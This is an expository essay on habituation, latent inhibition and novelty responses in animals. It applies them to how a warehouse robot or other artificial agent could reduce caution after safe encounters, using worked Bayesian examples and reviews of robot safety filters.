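# Habituation and latent inhibition as models for relaxing caution after safe exposure

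## Novelty, caution and the problem of relaxing it

Habituation is the decline of a response to a stimulus that recurs without consequence. In latent inhibition, an animal that has repeatedly met a stimulus without consequence is slower to learn that the stimulus predicts something important. Psychologists have studied both effects mainly in laboratory animals. Together, they mean that after repeated safe exposure to a stimulus, an animal reacts less warily to it and takes longer to learn that it has become dangerous.

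Designers of robots and other artificial agents face a similar problem. An agent that meets something unfamiliar may have good reason to be cautious, by which we mean protecting itself or others in ways that hinder its task, such as slowing down, keeping a distance, stopping or asking for help. If the agent meets the thing a hundred times and nothing happens, the caution begins to seem wasteful. Someone then has to decide how much of it to drop, and on what evidence.

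### Why unfamiliar things deserve caution, and what it costs

Most animals become alert when they meet an unfamiliar stimulus. They may avoid it or investigate it, and often do both. The fearful side of this novelty response is called neophobia, which *A neuro‐behavioural model of neophobia* (Dorfman, Subach and Scharf, 2026) defines broadly as an aversive response to novelty. The usual test puts a strange object beside familiar food and measures how long the animal takes to start eating. *A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia* (Miller, Šlipogor and colleagues, 2025) used this test on 1,439 birds of 136 species and found that the object delayed feeding overall.

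Species with narrower diets hesitated longer, with the extra delay falling by about a minute for each additional category of food a species eats. Migratory species waited roughly 136 seconds longer than non-migratory ones, although the margin of error is wide (6 to 275 seconds). The researchers had predicted this difference, reasoning that migrants pass through many places and have little chance to get to know any of them.

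An animal can find out whether something new is dangerous by trying it, but the trial takes time and may be fatal. *Microhabitat conditions drive uncertainty of risk and shape neophobic responses* (2023), a study of guppies, presents neophobia, the wariness of new things, as a way for prey to respond to possible threats without the time and danger of learning about them first. A wary animal is also less likely to eat something toxic, and because it explores less, it may run into fewer predators.

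The same reluctance also has disadvantages. A guppy that hides from every strange smell misses food, and it cannot court or defend a territory while it hides. *Neophobia in 10 ungulate species* (2021) adds the energy used in vigilance and a possible increase in stress-related deaths. Even organisms without a brain lose something when they respond to a disturbance. In *Habituation as optimal filtering*, Gershman (2024) describes *Mimosa*, a plant that loses photosynthesis when it folds its leaflets in response to touch, and *Stentor*, a single-celled pond organism that stops feeding when it contracts in response to a disturbance. Both stop responding if the disturbance continues. A *Mimosa* that instead stayed folded for as long as rain fell would keep losing photosynthesis to avoid something harmless.

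How much wariness benefits an animal depends on its habitat. Dorfman and colleagues point out that mistaking a harmful novelty for a harmless one is more dangerous in a risky habitat, while exploration is beneficial in a safe one. Domesticated rats and birds are less neophobic than their wild relatives, even when both grow up in the same captive conditions, so the difference is probably inherited. Dorfman and colleagues also argue that no animal perceives anything as completely new. If they are right, novelty is a matter of degree, and an animal reacts even to a first encounter according to how similar the stimulus is to things it has already met or fears innately.

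### Three effects of harmless experience

Someone who moves into a flat beside a railway wakes when the first night train goes past. After two weeks the trains no longer wake her, but when she returns from a month away, the first train wakes her again. This is habituation, in which an unlearned response fades as a stimulus is repeated and recovers after the stimulus has been absent for a while. The fading counts as habituation only if it comes from learning. The 2009 definition by Rankin and colleagues, which *Habituation to pain* quotes, excludes cases in which the sense organ has merely stopped registering the stimulus or the muscles have tired.

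Latent inhibition concerns what happens if a harmless stimulus later starts to signal an outcome. For example, people who have had several fairly painless dental treatments before a traumatic one are less likely to develop dental anxiety, according to evidence brought together in *A machine learning approach to investigate the role of fear of pain* (2025). The painless visits count as preexposure, which means presenting a stimulus without consequence before pairing it with an outcome. This pattern suggests latent inhibition, but as *Study protocol of an investigation of attention and prediction error as mechanisms* (2023) acknowledges, experiments had not established that the earlier visits cause the protection. Another possible explanation is that people who are calm about dentists go more often.

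The evidence for latent inhibition is firmer in animals than in people. *Human latent inhibition* (Byrom, Msetfi and Murphy, 2018) describes the original experiment, in which Lubow and Moore presented a stimulus to animals ten times with no outcome and then began to pair it with one. The animals needed 26 pairings to reach a set standard of responding, against 19 for a new stimulus. Theorists disagree about whether the animal pays less attention to the familiar stimulus, or learns the new association normally but has trouble retrieving it. Byrom and colleagues also examined 59 studies of human adults. Of these, 52 found some slowing, but none had the controls needed to attribute it to preexposure alone, since human volunteers generally receive instructions and often a distracting task as well.

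If the painful treatment comes first, the patient learns to dread the chair, and a run of painless visits afterwards reduces the dread. This is extinction, the decline of a learned response when the stimulus no longer brings the outcome it once predicted. The original learning remains. *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* (Anderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which covers 242 articles, describes the old fear memory as competing with a newer memory of safety. Fear can return simply because time has passed, and most experimenters look for this after about a day.

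A painless visit to the dentist can have different effects depending on when it happens. It can weaken an unlearned response, such as being startled by the noise of the drill. It slows later learning if it happens before any pain, and weakens a response already learned if it happens after the pain.

Jordan, Todd and colleagues (2015), in *Habituation, latent inhibition, and extinction*, followed the whole sequence in the same rats. Thirsty rats licked at a water spout while a loudspeaker occasionally played 20 seconds of white noise. The experimenters counted the licks during the noise and in the 20 seconds before it, then calculated what share of the total came during the noise. A share of 0.5 means the rat ignored the noise, and a share near zero means it stopped drinking.

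Half of the 28 rats heard the noise ten times a day for two days. They almost stopped drinking at the first noise, with a share of 0.07. Two days later, habituation had raised their share to 0.48, compared with 0.12 for the other rats, which were then hearing the noise for the first time. The experimenters then followed the noise with a foot shock once a day for four days. On the second day, after a single shock, the preexposed rats still drank more during the noise than the others, which is the sign of latent inhibition. By the third day the difference was no longer statistically reliable. The experimenters then played the noise without shock for six days, and drinking recovered in both groups.

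The preexposed rats recovered more slowly, which surprised the researchers because earlier experiments had found either no difference or faster extinction after preexposure. Extinction was slower again in a second experiment, which was run in another laboratory and used lever pressing instead of licking. The order of harmless and harmful encounters may therefore have lasting effects that cannot be predicted from the number of each alone.

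The two groups in this experiment already differed sharply on the first day of shocks, before any shock was given. A researcher who had not recorded the response to the noise alone could have mistaken this difference for slow learning about danger, when it was only the weaker response of animals used to the noise. Jordan and colleagues think that some published reports of latent inhibition may rest on this mistake. In their second experiment, the noise hardly disturbed the rats to begin with, so there was almost no response to habituate, but latent inhibition still appeared. An animal's current reaction is separate from how quickly it will learn later, and a rule for an artificial agent has to set both.

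### A warehouse robot meets an unfamiliar machine

Gershman treats the fading response as the result of inference. The organism gathers evidence about whether its situation is threatening and responds according to the probability that it is. He notes that this resembles models in behavioural ecology of how an animal decides whether an unfamiliar object is safe to approach. If habituation can be written as an inference, a designer can specify that inference for a machine and examine it.

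A warehouse robot, for example, may meet a new kind of machine in an aisle. It can stop and ask a person, pass slowly, or pass at normal speed. Each meeting with this kind of machine is an encounter, and a run of encounters in which the robot observes no harm is a safe record. The robot has to estimate the harm probability, which is the chance that one encounter causes harm, here when the robot passes at normal speed.

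Passing slowly adds a loss of 1 unit compared with passing normally, where a unit might stand for a few seconds of work. Harm during a normal pass is a loss of 10,000 units. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that a slow robot always stops in time to avoid harm. If the probability of harm is *p*, a normal pass has an average loss of 10,000 × *p* units, so it is better than a slow pass only when *p* is below 1 in 10,000. Asking a person takes up the person's time as well as the robot's, so it is worthwhile mainly when the answer could settle whether to slow down.

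### Estimating the danger by counting

The simplest way to learn *p* is to count. Before the first encounter, let the robot treat every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. Suppose the robot then records *s* safe encounters and *h* harmful ones. If *p* never changes and the encounters are independent of one another, the probability of any particular record of that kind is

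*p*^*h* × (1 − *p*)^*s*

Bayes' rule reweights each possible value of *p* by this quantity, so that values which make the record likely gain weight and the rest lose it. The average of *p* under the new weights is the estimate:

(*h* + 1) / (*s* + *h* + 2)

Pierre-Simon Laplace derived the rule in the eighteenth century while working on the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. One can read it as an ordinary proportion with two imaginary encounters added, one safe and one harmful.

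Before any encounters, the estimate is 1/2. It falls to 1/12, or about 8.3 per cent, after 10 safe passes and to 1/102, just under 1 per cent, after 100. The expected loss from a normal pass is 5,000 units at the start, about 833 after 10 safe passes and about 98 after 100, while going at normal speed still saves 1 unit. On these figures, even 100 safe passes come nowhere near justifying a normal pass, though they would reassure most people.

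The estimate reaches 1 in 10,000 only after 9,998 safe passes. Suppose the robot makes all of them slowly and can tell each time whether the machine did anything that would have caused harm at full speed, though the second assumption is generous. By then caution will have used up 9,998 units, almost as many as the accident it was guarding against would have. Much of the delay comes from the prior. A uniform prior implies that an unknown machine is as likely as not to cause harm at the first pass, which is absurd for most things that anyone would leave on a warehouse floor. The imaginary harmful encounter that this prior adds is the only harmful one counted throughout the safe record.

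The opposite fault is just as easy to find. In Aesop's fable *The Fox and the Lion* (translated by Gibbs, 2002), a fox nearly dies of fright when she first sees a lion, is less afraid the second time, and the third time walks up and talks to him. By the counting rule, two harmless meetings should have lowered her estimate from 1/2 to 1/4, but nothing in the story makes the lion less dangerous by the third meeting.

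### How fast caution falls and how readily it returns

A schedule is the rule that says how much caution remains after a given history of encounters. The counting formula and the break-even point already give one, which is to pass slowly while the estimate is above 1 in 10,000 and at normal speed once it is below. So far, the calculation has tested only how caution decreases.

Suppose the robot has now passed the machine safely 20,000 times. Its estimate of the chance of harm is 1 in 20,002, and it passes at normal speed. Then the machine harms something, causing a loss of 10,000 units. The estimate rises to 2/20,003, which is still just under 1 in 10,000, so under the schedule the robot passes at normal speed the next time too. It would slow down only if a second accident followed immediately. If the same accident had happened at the first encounter, the estimate would have risen to 2/3.

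This looks much like latent inhibition, and one of the explanations that Byrom and colleagues review is that the animal similarly pools its harmless encounters with the later harmful ones. Whether the slowness is a fault depends on whether the machine has changed, which can't be determined from the count. If the machine is the same, 20,000 safe passes are strong evidence and one accident should not outweigh them. But if someone fitted it with a new arm the night before, most of that evidence no longer applies.

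At the other extreme, a designer could reset the robot to its starting estimate after any accident. If the machine had not changed, this would add another 9,998 slow passes, which together would be nearly as bad as a second accident, in response to what may have been bad luck. A schedule therefore has to set both how fast caution falls while nothing happens and how readily it returns after an accident. In the counting rule, the length of the safe record determines both, so a record long enough to let the robot run at normal speed also makes it slow to give up that speed after an accident.

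## How habituation makes a response to the unfamiliar fade

Under the counting rule, the warehouse robot's caution changes only when the robot meets the machine. A habituated animal's response also recovers between meetings, while the stimulus is absent. It also depends on how strong the stimulus is, how often it occurs and what else happens around it. Thompson and Spencer listed most of these regularities in 1966. Rankin, Abrams and colleagues revised the list in *Habituation revisited* (2009), after a meeting of researchers who work on many species. They changed few of the older features in substance and added a tenth.

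### Which of the ten features a schedule should copy

When a stimulus repeats, the response shrinks until it levels off at zero or above. The decline is often exponential, with the largest drops at the start. A caution schedule should include a similar decline, because constant caution would be as burdensome at the thousandth harmless encounter as at the first. But there is no reason for caution to decline at the same speed. The rats that Jordan and colleagues tested hardly reacted to the noise after 20 presentations, whereas the calculation for the robot required thousands of passes.

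If the stimulus then stops appearing for a while, the response recovers at least partly. Whether a schedule should also restore caution after a gap depends on what could have changed in the meantime. A machine that stood in an open warehouse for a month may have a new part or a new operator, so a robot has reason to slow down when it next passes. If the machine was locked in a storeroom for that month, its absence adds almost no danger.

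Some habituation can last for hours, days or weeks after the stimulus stops, and an animal that has habituated and recovered several times loses its response faster each time. Both features are worth copying in a robot. If it erased its record whenever someone switched it off, it would have to repeat all its slow passes. When it returns to a machine it knows, it should need fewer slow passes than it did at first.

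Repetition still has an effect after the response has levelled off, for example by delaying recovery. A schedule should likewise keep counting encounters after caution has reached its lowest level, since they are still evidence. The drawback appeared in the warehouse, where a record of 20,000 safe passes kept the robot from slowing down after an accident.

Animals habituate faster when a stimulus comes more often, but they also recover faster afterwards. Gershman discusses a 1970 experiment in which Davis exposed rats to startling stimuli at different spacings, then gave them all the same final test. The rats that had received widely spaced stimuli responded less on this test, so the quick drop produced by rapid repetition evidently did not last. A schedule for relaxing caution should not reproduce that quick drop. A hundred passes in one afternoon share the same operator, load and state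 of repair, so we learn less about a machine from them than from a hundred passes spread over a year.

Responses to weak stimuli fade faster than responses to strong ones, and the response to a very intense stimulus may not fade noticeably. A schedule for relaxing caution can copy this by using the severity of the possible harm in place of the intensity of the stimulus. An animal may have little more than loudness or size to judge danger by. A designer usually knows more, and can make caution fall more slowly for a forklift than for a cardboard box, even if the forklift is quiet.

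The decline is partly specific to the stimulus. In *Horse Behavior, Physiology and Emotions during Habituation to a Treadmill*, the horses' flight responses fell as they met obstacles repeatedly, then returned to the starting level when a treadmill replaced the obstacles. Their nostrils flared more at the treadmill than they had at the beginning. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, review evidence that habituation can also be specific to the context, meaning the surroundings and conditions of the encounter. A schedule for relaxing caution should be specific in both ways, because safe passes beside one machine in a dry, well-lit aisle are weaker evidence about a different machine, or about the same one on a wet floor.

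Dishabituation is the return of a habituated response after a different, usually strong, stimulus. Stahlman (2011) tested it in crabs that had stopped withdrawing from a visual predator. A 10-second noise at 89 decibels had no significant effect. After a 50-second noise at 95 decibels, the crabs withdrew from the predator again, although the noise was unrelated to it. A robot should copy this selectively. After a crash in the next aisle, it should slow down beside a machine that the crash could have damaged, but not beside everything else.

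If the strong stimulus keeps recurring, it gradually stops restoring the response. A robot could usefully copy this feature for an alarm that someone tests every Monday, but copying it for an alarm that signals real faults would be dangerous.

### A memory that leaks

Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann (2026), in *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales*, ask how simple a system can be and still habituate. In their view, only the decline and recovery are essential, and the other features appear in only some habituating systems.

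A response that merely faded with time would decline but never recover, so the fading has to depend on recent input. Their model therefore contains a memory, *x*, that fills while the stimulus is present and leaks all the time:

*x*′ = β*u* − α*x*

Here *u* is the strength of the stimulus at a given moment and *x*′ is the rate at which the memory changes. The constant β sets how quickly the stimulus fills the memory, and α sets how quickly the memory leaks. The response, *y*, is the stimulus scaled down by the memory:

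*y* = *u* / (1 + *x*^*N*)

When the memory is empty, the response equals the stimulus. As the memory fills, the response shrinks, and *N* controls how sharply. The model includes the division because a purely linear system cannot habituate. Such a system's response to two stimuli is the sum of its responses to each one alone, so if responses cannot be negative, an earlier stimulus can never reduce the response to a later one.

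A version in discrete steps is easy to calculate by hand. Let *N* and the strength of every stimulus be 1. Each presentation adds 1 to the memory, and 80 per cent of the memory remains when the next presentation is due.

| Presentation | Memory just before it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1.00 |
| Second | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Third | 1.44 | 0.41 |
| Fourth | 1.95 | 0.34 |
| After many | 4.00 | 0.20 |
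| After ten skipped presentations | 0.43 | 0.70 |

The response levels off at 0.20 when the memory reaches 4, because each presentation then raises the memory to 5 and it decays to 80 per cent of that, which is 4 again. During the ten skipped presentations the memory falls to 0.43, which brings the response back to 0.70.

This small model also reproduces some of the other features of habituation. If the presentations came half as often, only 64 per cent of the memory would remain after each interval and the response would level off at 0.36, so more frequent stimuli produce more habituation. A second series after the ten skipped presentations would give responses of 0.70, 0.47 and 0.37, lower at each step than in the first series, but only because the memory had not faded completely. In animals, however, Gershman points out that the second decline is faster even when the response has returned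 to roughly its original level.

In animals, the response to a weak stimulus fades more than the response to a strong one, but the model predicts the opposite. In the model, a stimulus twice as strong fills the memory twice as fast, so the response to it falls to 11 per cent of its starting value instead of 20 per cent. Smart and colleagues correct this by adding a gate in front of the memory that weakens strong inputs. They suggest separate memories for different kinds of stimulus to account for specificity, and a second stimulus that drains the memory to account for dishabituation.

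These equations have no term for harm. If the twentieth presentation injures the animal, it still adds 1 to the memory, and the response to the twenty-first is still about 0.20. The words "without consequence" in the definition of habituation describe a condition that the experimenter arranges, not one that the model represents. The model also cannot produce latent inhibition, because it cannot learn that a stimulus predicts anything. Smart and colleagues give the example of an electronic circuit with a capacitor and a diode, whose output voltage falls under repeated pulses and recovers at rest. A robot that used the same rule for its caution would relax around anything it met often enough, however dangerous, and would be wary of even the safest objects again after a long weekend away from them.

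How far a response should fall is a separate question. Nicoletti, Bruzzone and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal information gain at the onset of habituation to repeated stimuli*, studied a related model in which the response slowly builds up a store that suppresses the receptor. They calculated how much information the response carries about the incoming signal and found that the gain in information peaks at an intermediate level of habituation. They also compared the model with neural activity in a zebrafish larva during repeated looming stimuli, which imitate something approaching fast. Because their measure doesn't account for whether the source is dangerous, the result is at most a reason for a designer to keep a robot's sensors responsive after its caution has fallen.

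### The response as an estimate of danger

In Gershman's model, the organism's inference is about a hidden state, which is the true intensity of whatever is out there. The organism receives only noisy signals of it. Bayes' rule turns the signals into an estimate, *m*, with a standard deviation, σ, that expresses how uncertain the estimate is. The response is the probability that the hidden state exceeds a danger threshold, ψ:

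*y* = Φ((*m* − ψ) / σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. When the uncertainty is small, the response is close to 0 if the estimate is well below the threshold and close to 1 if it is well above.

Gershman's simulations use a threshold of 0.5 and a noise variance of 0.3. Before any signal, the organism expects a state of 0 with a variance of 1, so the probability of danger is 0.31. If we also assume that the state never changes, the estimate after *n* signals of strength *s* is *ns* / (*n* + 0.3), and the variance is 0.3 / (*n* + 0.3). The table shows the resulting responses to a weak stimulus (*s* = 0.2) and a strong one (*s* = 0.8).

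| Presentations so far | Response to weak stimulus | Response to strong stimulus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.95 |

The uncertainty shrinks at the same rate in both columns. With the weak stimulus, the organism becomes more certain that the state is below the threshold, so it habituates. With the strong stimulus, it becomes more certain that the state is above the threshold, and the response grows, which psychologists call sensitization. In the full model, frequent presentations speed up both processes, and Gershman notes that Groves and Thompson did find stronger sensitization when intense stimuli came more often.

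The full model also lets the hidden state drift, so old signals gradually become less relevant. During a rest, uncertainty grows again and the response recovers. This recovery is justified because the situation may have changed while the organism was receiving no signals, whereas the leaky memory provides no such justification. Evidence also carries over between stimuli according to how similar they are. A strong new stimulus therefore raises the estimate for the familiar one, which explains dishabituation in the model. From this, Gershman derives the testable prediction that dishabituation should be stronger where habituation was more specific to its stimulus.

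This model is a better starting point for a caution schedule than a leaky memory, because the response follows a probability of danger and repetition alone does not lower it. However, the model's only evidence is signal strength. The organism never observes an outcome, and "dangerous" means "above the threshold". That may work for *Stentor* in a pond where harmful disturbances are stronger than harmless ones. A bare live cable is silent and still, so it would produce only weak signals and the estimated danger would fall towards zero. To use the model for a robot, a designer would have to replace signal strength with something closer to harm, such as damage or near misses.

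### How machines measure novelty

An older theory, which Gershman traces to the physiologist Sokolov, holds that the organism forms an expectation of the stimulus and responds to the mismatch between the two. Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues defend a related theory by the psychologist Allan Wagner in *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* (2019). According to Wagner, a stimulus has less effect when its representation is already active in short-term memory, either because the stimulus has just occurred or because the animal expects it in that context. Recent occurrence explains why the response declines within a session, and context explains why some of that decline remains days later in the same place. Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues reproduced all ten features in simulations of this theory. On both accounts, the response fades because the stimulus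 has become expected. Engineers have built novelty detectors on much the same principle.

*Detecting Novel Features of an Environment Using Habituation* (Marsland, Nehmzow and Shapiro, 2000) describes a robot that habituated to corridors. The robot followed a wall for 10 metres and took readings from 16 sonar sensors about every 10 centimetres. A small neural network sorted the readings into 100 groups by similarity. Each group had its own connection to an output, and that connection weakened whenever a reading fell into the group. The connection's strength was the novelty score, which started at 1 and could fall no lower than about 0.05. In the version tested, the connections did not recover with time.

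The novelty scores, added up along the corridor after subtracting the minimum, fell from 9.17 on the first run to 0.30 by the sixth. When Marsland and colleagues then opened a door, the total rose to 1.44, with a clear burst of novelty at the doorway. It fell to 0.37 after one more learning run and to 0.01 after another. No part of the system identified what lay behind the door, so it would have habituated just as fast to an open lift shaft that gave the same sonar readings.

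Marsland's filter is close to a visit count, the simplest novelty signal. The agent counts how often it has been in each situation and converts the count into a score that falls as the count rises. If the score is one divided by the square root of the count, for example, it is 0.1 after 100 visits. Counting works when situations repeat exactly, but two camera images are almost never identical, so robots with cameras commonly use prediction error instead.

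*Learning to See through Action* (2026) describes two widely used methods of measuring novelty by prediction error. In the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, the agent predicts the outcome of its own action. In random network distillation, one neural network is trained to predict the output of another, which has fixed random weights. Its error is large for unfamiliar observations and shrinks as similar ones recur. Both methods were developed to make agents explore, so they reward the agent for finding large errors. A designer can instead use large errors as a signal for the agent to hold back.

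In random network distillation, the agent predicts an arbitrary function of the image. An error near zero therefore means that the agent has had plenty of practice with similar images, whether or not they came before an accident. An agent that predicts real outcomes can also miss rare harm, because such harm seldom appears in ordinary experience. Suppose the warehouse machine causes harm on one pass in 1,000, which is ten times the level at which the robot should still slow down. The chance that the first 100 passes are all uneventful is 0.999^100, or about 90 per cent. In that case, the robot learns to predict the next uneventful pass with almost no error, although the probability of harm is still 1 in 1,000.

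Prediction error can also stay high when there is no danger. A lamp that flickers at random never becomes predictable, so a robot that slowed down in proportion to its prediction error would always slow down near it. Similarly, exploring agents that seek large errors can get stuck on noise. Some methods in *Learning to See through Action* avoid this by rewarding improvement in the predictions, or by first subtracting the error that the agent should expect. A caution rule could use the same subtraction to let the robot get used to the lamp, but this would not help with the rare accident.

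### Using prediction error to trigger caution

Recent robots use such signals as warnings. The failure monitor FIPER combines random network distillation with a measure of how uncertain the robot's planned actions are. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared FIPER with a clock that had no sensors and raised an alarm after a set number of steps. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs that set off the alarm and the share of successful runs that did not. Random guessing scores 0.5.

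The clock equalled or beat FIPER on four of the five tasks. On PushT it scored 0.971, against 0.712 for FIPER. This is because a successful run stops when the robot succeeds, while a failed one tends to continue until time runs out, so a long run is probably a failure. FIPER looked better on a measure that gives more credit for early alarms, where the clock never significantly beat it. Li and colleagues also compared only runs still going at a quarter of the maximum length, where the clock can do no better than guess. There the novelty signal alone scored 0.575 on one task and 0.650 on another. On PushT, the whole monitor was no better than chance at any of the points they checked. Unfamiliarity therefore gives a weak warning of failure that varies with the task.

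Other researchers combine unfamiliarity with a separate estimate of danger. They use a safety filter, a program that overrides the robot's chosen action if it predicts that the action will end in failure. The filter relies on a world model, which is trained to predict what will happen after each action. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give the example of a world model whose training data contained no case of a simulated car entering a certain forbidden area. When the model had to predict what would happen if the car drove in, it wrongly predicted that the car would jump to a safe place.

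Their remedy is to train several predictors and measure how much they disagree. The filter treats a predicted state as a failure if it looks like a known failure, or if the predictors disagree more than they normally do on familiar data. So the robot avoids what it cannot predict, much as a neophobic animal does. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) uses the same approach.

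However, predictors that learned from the same data can all make the same mistake. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) placed a slippery patch in the path of a simulated car, which moved one and a half times as fast on the patch as it had in training. The disagreement measure hardly changed, and the car crashed. Cao and Bansal's own filter instead measures the error between each prediction and the observation that follows. This error rose sharply as soon as the car reached the patch, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time.

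The filter uses past errors to draw a margin around its next prediction and evaluates the action by the most dangerous state within that margin. At the start, when it has little data, it uses the widest margin allowed. Later it chooses a margin that would have covered a target share of past errors, initially 80 per cent. In the robot arm experiments, each error outside the margin raised that share by 4 percentage points, and each error inside it lowered the share by 1.

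In simulated tests with the arm, Cao and Bansal disturbed the world model's timing or fed it out-of-date images. The filter from Seo and colleagues had the fewest failures, but it treated so much as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled before finishing the task. The arm completed more tasks with Cao and Bansal's filter. When a real arm threw a tomato into a bin using out-of-date images, their filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best rival filter. They caution that their method reacts to errors after they appear and gives no formal guarantee of safety.

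These systems do account for harm, through an estimate of danger that the filter learns from recorded failures. For the simulated arm, 1,286 of the 3,000 training runs had ended in failure. When the prediction error falls, the filter relies on that estimate again, so the arm still avoids a vase it could knock over, however familiar the vase has become. This protects only against the kinds of failure that the filter can recognise from the recordings. If a hazard is missing from them and the robot predicts its surroundings accurately, neither the estimate of danger nor the prediction error makes it slow down.

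## How a harmless history slows later learning

A robot in that position finds out about the hazard only when it causes harm. Its behavior after that depends on how quickly it learns from the harm, and a harmless history puts animals at a disadvantage here. Psychologists have argued for more than sixty years about why. The answer matters to a designer because an agent that fails to learn about a danger needs a different repair from one that learns about it but fails to act on that knowledge.

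### The original experiment

In the 1950s, psychologists knew that letting a rat explore a maze with no food in it could either help or hinder the rat when food appeared later. One explanation for the hindrance was that the rat learned responses while exploring that interfered with the new ones. As Byrom and colleagues recount, Lubow and Moore tested this idea in 1959 with a single stimulus instead of a maze. They trained sheep and goats to bend a leg at a signal. Ten harmless presentations of the signal beforehand raised the number of pairings the animals needed from 19 to 26.

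A total like this doesn't show how the animals fell behind. Rescorla later followed the learning trial by trial in two groups of rats that pressed a lever for food. One group had already encountered a stimulus without any consequence. When Rescorla began following the stimulus with a shock, both groups at first pressed as often during the stimulus as at other times. Both gradually stopped pressing during it, but the preexposed rats stopped more slowly. Because the groups started at the same level, a difference in their first reactions to the stimulus cannot explain why the preexposed rats were slower.

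### Attention, context and retrieval

The Rescorla-Wagner model (1972), the best-known equation for this kind of learning, cannot produce latent inhibition. In the model, the animal's prediction of an outcome changes in proportion to the prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the animal expected. During preexposure the animal expects no shock and gets none, so the prediction stays at zero. The learning rate depends only on fixed properties, such as how loud or bright the stimulus is, so the first shock has the same effect as it would after a new stimulus.

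Pearce and Hall proposed in 1980 that the learning rate itself changes with experience. They called it associability, meaning how readily a stimulus enters into new learning. In their theory, animals attend to stimuli whose consequences they cannot yet predict and lose interest in stimuli whose consequences they know. Fixman, Abati and colleagues (2026), in *PALMS*, describe software that simulates several theories of learning, including a later version of this one by Pearce, Kaye and Hall:

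new α = γ|λ − *V*| + (1 − γ)α

change in *V* = *S*βαλ

Here α is the associability of the stimulus and *V* is the outcome the animal predicts. The size of the actual outcome is λ, which is zero when nothing happens. The constants *S* and β are the strengths of the stimulus and the outcome, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the latest encounter. The second equation applies when the outcome is at least as large as the prediction. A parallel equation applies when an expected outcome does not occur.

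During preexposure both λ and *V* are zero, so each harmless encounter multiplies associability by 1 − γ. Suppose γ and *S* times β are both 0.2, and a new stimulus has an associability of 1. Ten harmless encounters then reduce its associability to 0.8^10, or about 0.11, and a hundred reduce it almost to zero. The table shows how the prediction grows when an outcome of size 1 begins to follow the stimulus.

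| Pairings so far | Prediction, new stimulus | After 10 harmless encounters | After 100 harmless encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.32 |

A hundred harmless encounters slow learning only a little more than ten do. In either case the first outcome is a complete surprise, which raises associability to at least 0.2 before the second pairing. This limit on the slowness would be useful in a robot with a very long safe record. A low γ preserves associability for longer during the harmless period but makes it recover more slowly afterwards. The original Pearce–Hall equation did not average over encounters, so associability fell to zero after a single harmless one, which Fixman and colleagues list among the equation's undesirable results.

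In 1975, Mackintosh had proposed almost the reverse, that attention goes to the stimuli that best predict an outcome. Fixman and colleagues simulated a modern version of this theory and found that it predicted no slowing after preexposure alone. It did better on a related effect, learned irrelevance, in which the outcome first occurs equally often with and without the stimulus, and later learning is slowed even more than after harmless exposure. The Pearce–Kaye–Hall equations wrongly predicted that harmless exposure would slow learning more, and only two hybrid models in the software reproduced both effects correctly. A warning light that has come on at random, before breakdowns and on trouble-free days alike, may therefore be harder to learn from than one that has come on only on trouble-free days.

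Wagner's explanation extends his account of habituation, in which a stimulus has less effect when the animal expects it. During preexposure, the animal associates the stimulus with the place where it occurs. The place then makes the animal expect the stimulus, and an expected stimulus is slow to form new associations. If this is right, latent inhibition should weaken when the harmful pairings happen somewhere else. It should also weaken if the animal first spends time in the old place without the stimulus, so that the association between them fades. Byrom and colleagues cite experiments that found the second effect and others that cast doubt on it.

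Bouton and other theorists argue that the difficulty arises later, at retrieval. On their account, the animal learns about the harm at the normal speed, but its older memory of the stimulus followed by nothing interferes with its newer memory of the stimulus followed by harm. The right conditions should therefore reveal what the animal has learned. Experimenters have weakened latent inhibition by presenting the outcome in a different place, which would be hard to explain if the animal had learned little about the stimulus.

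A robot that has passed a machine safely many times may remain incautious after an accident for either of two reasons. Its learning rate for that machine may have fallen so low that the accident hardly changes its estimate of the danger. Or it may have recorded the accident properly, but its controller still selects the routine built up over the safe passes, in which case raising the learning rate would not help.

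### Changing dopamine during preexposure

Kutlu, Zachry and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these explanations by recording and altering brain activity in mice while a stimulus became familiar. They used a fluorescent sensor to measure dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain. Five mice heard a burst of white noise six or seven times a day for two days. The first noise triggered dopamine release even though nothing followed it, and the response shrank with repetition, both within the first day and from one day to the next.

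Other mice heard a harmless tone or saw a harmless light 33 times in each of four sessions. The experimenters then paired both this familiar stimulus and a new one with a foot shock. Before the first shock, the mice froze no more to one stimulus than to the other. By the end of the first shock session, they froze more to the new stimulus, which also produced a clear dopamine response while the familiar one did not. Both differences had disappeared by the end of the second shock session. Neither difference appeared in mice that received the harmless presentations in one place and the shocks in another.

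To test whether the dopamine mattered, Kutlu and colleagues put light-sensitive proteins into the cells that release it, so that they could raise or suppress the release with light from an optical fibre during each harmless presentation. Mice whose dopamine they raised later learned about the familiar stimulus as quickly as about a new one, while suppressing dopamine made latent inhibition stronger than in untreated mice and prolonged it into the second session. Raising dopamine during the first pairing with shock, after an ordinary preexposure, also removed latent inhibition.

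Kutlu and colleagues argue that their results count against Wagner's explanation, which attributes the slower learning to an association between the stimulus and the place. If Wagner were right, suppressing dopamine during preexposure should have hindered that association and weakened latent inhibition, but suppression strengthened it. Their argument works only if learning about the place depends on dopamine in the region where they suppressed it.

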